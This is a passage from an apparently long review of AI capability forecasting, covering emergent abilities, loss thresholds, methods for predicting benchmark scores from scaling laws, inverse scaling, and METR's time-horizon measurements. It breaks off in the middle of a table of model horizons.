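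Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created apparent jumps by changing how they measured performance. The error of a small image-reconstruction network fell smoothly as the network grew, but when they counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They concluded that some of the reported cases of emergence were artefacts of measurement, not that emergence is impossible.

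### What finer measures leave unexplained

The all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of 100-step jobs without error. At 99.9% it finishes 90%, so steady improvement on each step can make an unreliable model useful.

A finer measure may also fail to show when the jump will come. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks while scores were still near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the models were giving higher probability to the wrong answers as well as the right ones. The two separated only at the scale where scores took off. (Wei and colleagues also found jumps under measures that give partial credit for similar wording, but Schaeffer and colleagues showed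 in simulations that two of these, BLEU and ROUGE, can drop sharply after a small rise in errors.)

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides the strongest evidence that some thresholds are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text and plotted their scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese) they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

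On the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75. Their version adds up the squared errors for all four options, so 0.75 is the score of a model that gives each option 25%. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning to pick the right one. Part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA's Brier scores could have the same explanation.

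A loss threshold implies a size threshold. If the amount of data is fixed, loss follows L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model. Loss then falls below a threshold η when

$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Since loss is predictable, a developer who knew η could estimate when the ability would appear. With an exponent of 0.34, as in Chinchilla's formula, a 10% error in η − L∞ would shift the required size by about a third. The harder problem is that Du and colleagues found η from models that had already crossed it. Their figure of 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so developers cannot apply it to other models.

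### Predicting a threshold by fine-tuning

To find a threshold before any model reaches it, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. In other words, fine-tuning gives weaker models the ability, and more examples move the threshold further. They fitted

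$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where E is the loss at which the score leaves chance level and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. They then extrapolated D down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The researchers fitted the formula using only versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the stronger versions to see how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, it could predict emergence at 4.3 times the compute of the best model used for fitting. The multiple was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on a common-sense test. Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate these multiples amount to between five and eleven months of warning.

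Snell and colleagues also made a forecast about APPS, a hard programming test, that nobody has been able to check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of it, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. The forecast was that larger models trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A model of that size would have a loss only 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. The earlier tests counted a forecast as a success if it was within 0.1, which is less precise than it sounds because, by the same conversion, a 0.1 difference in loss is nearly a threefold difference in model size.

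### The role of chance

Almost all of these charts show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A chart with one run per size could therefore show either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

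The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss, so the scoring rule had not created the split. The longer sums also required a minimum model size. No two-layer model managed them, but some three-layer models did, although most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes. To test language models, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on a mix that was 10% MMLU questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and others scored near zero. A model three times larger learned the format every time.

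Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause inside the network by studying ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. In a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different time in each run. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens affect the next prediction, and the jump coincided with the network learning which ones to use. Copying these attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability.

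These results are compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of small skills at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly even though it learns each skill abruptly. It is unclear whether the abilities people most want to forecast improve smoothly, like the average, or appear abruptly, like a single skill. Two reviews from autumn 2026 differ on this. *Agentic Large Language Models* emphasises the smooth curves under finer metrics, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats abrupt changes as real and warns that laws fitted to small models are of limited help in predicting hazardous abilities. Repeated runs at frontier scale could help settle the question, but they are prohibitively expensive.

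### Jumps during reinforcement learning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, applied the p^k calculation to reinforcement learning. They rewarded models for single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success rates on the chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. If training raises the success rate on each step from 30% to 70%, the expected success rate on a five-step problem rises from 0.24% to 17%.

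Whether this is a new capability, as Wang and colleagues call it, depends on the definition of "new", because a model with a 0.24% success rate already solves such a problem about once in 400 attempts.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case. The researchers invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen it in training. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing because it never produced one, so they first rewarded the share of test cases each attempt passed. That score levelled off after about 100 training steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

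Here the finer measure had stopped rising before the jump, so it would not have helped anyone predict when the jump would come. But the puzzles all depended on one key strategy, which makes a sudden rise more likely than in a mixed set of problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such plateaus, in which training on shorter problems keeps improving skills that longer problems also need, long before the model earns any visible reward on the longer ones.

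Chance matters here too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewarded models at random, whether or not their answers were correct. Early versions of one model barely improved, but four of eight runs from a later version rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, which is called inverse scaling. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, which larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat. The trend did not last, and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model later beat chance by more than 20 percentage points on a multiple-choice version.

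A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes some of these declines to models doing only an easier part of the intended task. For example, a model that understands a question but overlooks the word "not" will score worse as its knowledge improves, until it is capable enough to notice the word. Other tasks used examples that suggested a misleading pattern.

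Scores on such tasks could therefore fall and then recover, in a U shape. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models with up to five times the training compute of the contest's largest. Scores recovered at the largest size on six of the 11 tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on four. On three of the six, however, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones, according to *Inverse Scaling*. Models showed the reverse pattern on a test of resisting instructions hidden in a text, improving with size and then getting worse.

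Some newer large models still do worse than smaller ones on certain problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models do worse, which make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Small models averaged 66.1% on these problems and large ones 41.5%, although choosing problems because large models fail them guarantees some gap. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers models that process both images and text. Step-by-step reasoning removed the larger model's typical disadvantage, but the larger model was still clearly worse in 96 of the 375 comparisons where it had originally done worse.

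Longer reasoning can also make models perform worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found this effect on some newly designed tasks, but mostly not on the contest's tasks.

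## Can a benchmark score be predicted before a model is trained?

A developer can often predict a score to within a few percentage points, but only if the small models used for the forecast share the large model's training recipe and, usually, can already solve some of the problems. Researchers have tested most methods on large models that already existed, which is easier than committing to a number in advance. Outsiders, who see only finished models from many developers, can estimate what score a given amount of compute has recently been enough to reach, but better training methods can quickly make these estimates too low.

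### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known advance forecast of a score concerns programming. HumanEval, a test from 2021, has 164 short problems. Each describes a Python function, and a program checks the model's code by running it. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered forecasts of its pass rate, the share of attempts that produce working code. The forecasts used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and followed a power law:

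$$-\text{mean}(\ln p) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Here p is the pass rate on one problem, the mean is taken over a set of problems, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The left side falls towards zero as the model improves, much as loss falls with compute.

This measure differs from the score people usually quote, which is the average pass rate. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%. Its average pass rate is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. A model that solves both problems 30% of the time has the same average of logarithms, but its average pass rate is 30%. A correct forecast of this measure therefore doesn't determine the average pass rate, which was 67% for GPT-4 and 48% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

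The logarithm also limits which problems a forecast can cover, because it is infinite when the pass rate is zero, and a very low pass rate takes a huge number of attempts to estimate. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty groups based on the smaller models' results. The published chart shows only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The company reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

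This is strong evidence that a coding score can follow a regular curve over a thousandfold range of compute. But the forecast covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve, and left out the 15 hardest, where success would have been most surprising. OpenAI also warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. Pass rates on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew, and GPT-4 did well on a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize on which earlier models had got worse with size.

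### From loss to a mark

Most scores are harder to predict than loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason in the arithmetic of multiple-choice tests. On many of these tests the model doesn't write anything. The testing software reads off the probability of each option and works out a mark in four steps:

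1. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything the model could write next. With the sign reversed, this is the loss on that answer.
2. It converts the logarithm back into a probability.
3. It divides that probability by the total for all the options on offer, ignoring anything else the model might have written.
4. It marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

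Invented numbers for one question with four options show what can happen on the way:

| Model | Loss on right answer | Probability of right answer | Probabilities of wrong options | Right answer's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.91 | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 40% | Right |
| Medium | 2.30 | 10% | 15%, 3%, 2% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 1.20 | 30% | 10%, 5%, 5% | 60% | Right |

The loss falls steadily as the models get larger, but the answer goes from right to wrong and back to right. The medium model picks a wrong option because it has learned that the option sounds plausible but not yet that it is wrong.

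Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on 12 benchmarks in five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the result at each step across a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right answer, but for only about 40% after the third step. The correlation was weaker still for the final mark. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

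Accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% gets the question right if the other three have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the remaining 60%. Shifts between wrong options don't cancel out over many questions, because they change the result only when one of those options is close to beating the right answer. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. Three of the same researchers found in 2023 that finer measures can make sudden jumps disappear, but the resulting smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

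One remedy would be to fit a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that as compute increased, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, presumably because models learned what kind of answer fits. But even when the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude, so it is unclear whether such trends would extrapolate.

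### Two steps or one

Code and written answers have no fixed list of wrong options, but predicting their scores still requires relating them to compute. Developers traditionally do this in two stages. They first predict the large model's loss from its compute, then predict its score from that loss, using a curve fitted to smaller models. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models, predicting scores from the loss on correct answers.

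Where the second curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted score. Models with the same loss can also get different scores. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found that on the Chinese exam C-Eval, small models could beat larger ones with the same loss, perhaps because the small ones had trained for longer to reach it. On GSM8K, two ways of adjusting the step size during training gave different scores at the same loss. These results conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score about equally.

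At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, removed the loss from the calculation and fitted the score to compute directly:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. A and α differ from test to test. The formula has the same form as a power law for loss, but it produces an S-curve for the score. If α is 0.3 and a model scores 4%, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to about 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%.

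The study included 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. The fit used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train a model of about 7 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Its predictions for 12 benchmarks, at up to 6.7 times that compute, were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Errors were below average on the two coding tests, at 1.7 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on a harder set called LBPP, although LBPP scores were so low that 1.5 points was 13% of the true value. The largest error was 5.6 points, on the maths test GSM8K.

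A more flexible formula, with extra parameters that let the curve bend, had an average error of 2.5 points. In a separate comparison, where the direct law's error was slightly lower at 1.5 points, the flexible formula was closest to the runs used for fitting but not to the larger ones. The two-stage methods predicted clearly worse, with errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points.

Krajewski and colleagues also extended the law to models trained on more or less text than Chinchilla's ratio:

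$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is Chinchilla's formula without the constant term that sets a minimum, on the assumption that a perfect model would score 100%. Its error on runs not used to fit it was 1.8 points. A version for HumanEval with several attempts per problem had an error of 2.8 points.

These results come from models that are fairly small by current standards. The largest used roughly an eighth of GPT-3's training compute. None had gone through post-training or used a mixture-of-experts architecture.

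### Grouping questions by difficulty

Models improve on a benchmark's easy and hard questions at different times, so the average score can follow a complicated curve even if the score on each question follows a simple one. If a model's pass rates on two questions are 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. If the rates are 55% and 45%, both methods give about 50%. A formula derived from loss is therefore more accurate for a group of questions of similar difficulty.

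Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, used this idea to predict the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters from eight smaller ones, with 122 million to 12 billion. The small models answered each question at least 100 times, which gave every question a profile of eight pass rates. Software then grouped questions with similar profiles. For each group, the researchers fitted

$$y(C) = g + (1 - g)\,e^{-aC^{-b} - c}$$

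where g is the score from guessing and c allows for a ceiling below 100%. With both set to zero, this is the same formula as Apple's, applied to one group of questions instead of a whole test.

Some groups barely improved with compute, or had curves that levelled off very low. The researchers dropped these and extrapolated the rest. They kept from 53% of the questions on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, to 94% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Finally, they converted the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score on the full test, using the relationship between the two scores in finished models.

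The 70-billion-parameter model had used about 27 times the compute of the largest small one. On eight benchmarks, the average error was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. The following table compares it with the other methods:

| Method | Tested by | Compute beyond the fitted range | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, straight-line link from loss to score | Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7× | 4.4 |
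| Two stages, S-curve link | Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7× | 4.7 |
| Direct power law | Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7× | 1.5 |
| Two stages | Xu and colleagues | 27× | 5.3 |
| Direct exponential formula | Xu and colleagues | 27× | 3.1 |
| Difficulty groups | Xu and colleagues | 27× | 1.6 |

The two groups used different models and tests, so only errors from the same paper are directly comparable. Both found that predictions were worse when they first predicted the loss and then used it to predict the benchmark score.

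The lowest average error depended partly on results from Qwen2-72B, an existing model of about the same size as the target, which Xu and colleagues used to convert the partial score into a full one. Qwen2-72B scored almost exactly the same as the target on GSM8K and within one point of it on two other tests. Without its results, the average error was 2.65 points, still the lowest in the comparison. A developer training the most capable model so far would have no such model to use. The method was also less accurate on a mixture of experts, where the average error was 3.1 points and the error on the coding test MBPP was 8.1.

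*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a fixed formula with a small neural network that learned from other models' training histories how scores develop. The paper reports an average error of 1.99 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to loss. But the network needs the model's own scores from earlier in training, so it can predict how a run is likely to finish only after the run has started.

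### Tests that small models fail

All of these methods work poorly when the small models score near zero, which is common on the tests of most interest. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried the earlier methods on tasks such as olympiad programming. An S-curve fitted to scores near zero could start rising at almost any point. In one case, a curve based on the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family predicted that a 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100% on the maths competition AIME, but it scored 12%.

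van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got around this by giving the small models help. They showed them the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. More help raised scores smoothly, and its effect was much like that of more compute. The researchers fitted both at once:

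$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

H is the amount of help and σ is the standard S-curve. The full formula also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. If a given amount of help is always worth the same increase in compute, results with help show the shape of the curve without help. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

The most detailed trial used Marin's Delphi models and GSM8K. Every Delphi model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scores 2% or less without help. The researchers used models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of the 10²³ model (25.9%) to within 3 points. An ordinary S-curve gave a prediction that was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and three tests, including the very difficult Humanity's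 Last Exam, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

This covers the same thousandfold range as GPT-4's coding forecast, but includes the problems that small models can't solve. However, it requires worked solutions and repeated training runs. With a single run at each amount of compute, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points instead of 3.3, which fits the earlier evidence that chance affects when small models learn a skill. Van Adrichem and colleagues also excluded from their main results any family that scored zero throughout, so we can't tell from those results how often the method gives a false alarm.

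### Why other researchers find much less regularity

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found scores much harder to predict than errors of two or three points suggest. Of 46 tasks re-examined from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, had no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

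The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Scores that stayed flat and then rose steeply failed the straight-line test, but Krajewski and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use S-curves, which are designed to fit that shape. Conversely, a test on which every model scores at chance shows no trend, yet anyone could predict the next score to within a point or two. The 39% figure is the share of tasks that passed the straight-line test, while the 1.5-point error measures how far predictions were from the actual scores.

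The choice of tests and models matters too. The 46 tasks included many narrow ones, some from BIG-Bench, while the more optimistic papers used eight or 12 well-known benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, because their results were noisy. They say reliable extrapolation begins only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tests. Average scores over many tests also tend to be smoother than scores on single tests.

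Small differences in set-up can change the shape of a scaling curve. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three followed different trends in each. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose cleanly in one study but not in the other, which used fewer answer options. On the reading test BoolQ, one study seemed to show no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

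The text used to measure loss can even reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. In one comparison, models trained on two collections of web text scored the same at equal loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better. On another test, which collection looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. This problem affects only methods that use loss to predict scores, and mainly when the training data differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal ability as long as they all train on the same data.

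Their own experiments suggest that poor tuning is another cause. Every training run has settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and small models were far more sensitive to them than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings gave a loss close to the best, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When the researchers tried only four settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law for loss. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Many small-scale studies try far fewer, so some of the irregularity in their results may come from badly tuned models.

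The optimistic and pessimistic findings are therefore compatible. A developer with a fixed recipe, well-tuned small models and a broad test has good reason to trust a forecast over a moderate range. With an unfamiliar test, the developer must first check that scores follow a regular curve, and can't do that if all the small models fail the test.

### Prediction from outside

Most people who want to forecast AI can't train a series of models, so they have to use published scores from models that differ in data, design and post-training. Often they must estimate the training compute too.

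Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled about 100 public models. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, so a few underlying dimensions of ability account for most of the differences in scores. In simplified form, for a model from family f,

$$\text{ability} = \theta_f \ln C + \nu_f$$

and each score is an S-curve in ability. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently a family turns compute into ability. The link from ability to scores is the same for every family, so models from different developers can all help to fit it.

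This made it possible to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps, from its results on simpler tests. But someone has to train a model before it can take those tests. To predict the score of a planned model, a forecaster needs the family's two constants, which can't be estimated for a new recipe because the family has no earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues found similar dimensions in their much larger collection. Three accounted for about 95% of the variation across six benchmarks, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. Compute therefore seems to raise general ability. Whether a model is better at maths or at following instructions presumably depends more on its data and post-training.

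Their main method avoids the differences between families by estimating only the edge that the top 2% of models exceed. Its formula is

$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C)$$

Here y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and y₀ + L is the highest. At 10²⁴ operations, the edge was at 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

Zhang and colleagues checked each period's edge against the next period's models, using only amounts of compute that appeared in both. The later periods lasted three months each. Across all six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the edge differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points. An edge with the same height at every amount of compute was off by 3.6 points. Compute clearly adds information, but less than the smooth curves might suggest. The researchers later tested 2,400 more models, released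 up to March 2026. The old edge was still above the best results on most benchmarks, and maths was again the main exception.

The edge is a reasonable guide to how openly available models trained with familiar amounts of compute will score over the next year or so. It has not been tested as a forecast for a frontier model trained with ten times the compute of any earlier model.

### How better methods move the curves

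If a new training method saves compute by a factor s, a model trained with compute C performs like an older model trained with sC. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic axis, the whole curve moves left by log₁₀ s. This can change a score substantially on a test where ten times the compute raises the score from 12% to 50% along an S-curve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as has been estimated, the saving is 2.8-fold in a year, and a model that would have scored 50% scores 71% with the same compute. With a sixfold saving, the 2025 estimate from benchmark scores, it scores 83%. The same savings would change the score much less near the top or bottom of the curve.

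A forecast based only on compute can therefore be 20 or 30 points too low after a year, even if the original curve was perfect. This error is larger than any difference between the fitting methods.

A single saving factor is also too simple. Zhang and colleagues' data show that the edge for maths rose mainly among models trained with a lot of compute, and hardly at all among those trained with little. Improvement also varied by subject. Over the period they studied, they estimate that the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition maths, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Better methods don't account for all of this, since a newer model of the same size may have trained on far more text and so used more compute.

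Post-training explains some of the difference between subjects. Models without post-training were already close to the edge on MMLU-Pro, but well below it in maths and instruction following, so better post-training has more room to raise scores in those areas. Leaked test questions could also raise maths scores, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they checked 90 results from frontier models. Models released after the 2025 AIME competition did not do significantly better on it than expected from their results on another maths test, although leaks could still have had a modest effect.

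Changes in training data can alter a curve in ways that can't be described as a reduction in the compute needed. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on web text alone, without the code and maths in their main mixture, scores on code and maths stayed at chance throughout the range they tested, while scores on general question-answering still improved along a regular curve.

Developers also save some of their best data for the end of training. Xu and colleagues gave their 70-billion-parameter model a final stage of high-quality text, about 12% as long as the training before it. Its score rose from 48.0% to 52.7% on the maths test MATH and from 68.0% to 73.2% on the coding test MBPP. Forecasts based on the earlier stage would have missed these gains. When the researchers gave the small models a similar final stage and repeated the forecast, the average error was 2.2 points. The forecast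 was within one point for coding, but off by 3.7 points for MATH and 4.8 for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A developer who knows about a change in training can account for much of its effect this way, but outsiders usually learn about such changes only after the model's release, if at all.

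## How steadily have programming and other abilities improved over time?

Models have improved at programming at a fairly regular rate since 2019, and faster since about 2024. The best-known evidence is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can handle, based on the time the task takes a human. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months since 2023. These growth rates have held up well under criticism, but the figures for individual models are much less certain, and in 2026 the strongest models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well.

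### From human working time to a time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the same work.

METR's 2026 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, some taking a few seconds and a few taking more than 20 hours. One task, which takes a specialist about eight hours, is to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip, according to a review on the site emptysqua.re. To measure how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and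 another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs the model on every task, usually six to eight times. Software lets the model use tools over many steps, up to a limit on time and tokens. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review any passes that look suspicious.

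The last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. METR gives the formula in a research note from March 2026:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The fitting software chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

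$$t_{80} = h \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.6, and the curve then gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
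| 24 hours | 40% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which is why the two horizons are so far apart. On the same curve, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

### What the number does not mean

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon measure how hard a task is, not how long the model works. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

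The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is also an average, and results vary between tasks of that length. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR times are newcomers to the problem, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Somebody who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day, and most jobs include work with other people that no program can mark. (Adding up short tasks doesn't help either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand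 people could share them out.)

The number applies only to the kinds of task in the suite. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Seven months, then four

Kwa and colleagues' chart began with GPT-2, a 2019 model with a horizon of about two seconds, a figure repeated in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). By early 2025 the best models had reached about an hour, a 1,800-fold increase, or nearly 11 doublings in six years. On a logarithmic axis, the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Linear growth fitted much worse, as did hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a particular date. In announcing the paper, METR (2025) was fairly confident only that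 the true rate lay between one and four doublings a year.

In January 2026 METR revised the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes how it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The doubling times came out as follows:

| Models included in the trend | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
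| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is hardly a test of the revision, because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The 131 days in the second row is the doubling time of 4.3 months that people now usually quote, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Growth had sped up on the original tasks too. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025, and called this only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

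The revised doubling time is shorter partly because of progress and partly because of new measurements of old models. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time assumed. In February 2025 the best horizon was about one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 3.3 hours a year later, or 3.6 with the more exact figure of 196 days. If it doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach 6.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

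That looks like a clear win for something faster than either trend, but the measurement isn't precise enough to show it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
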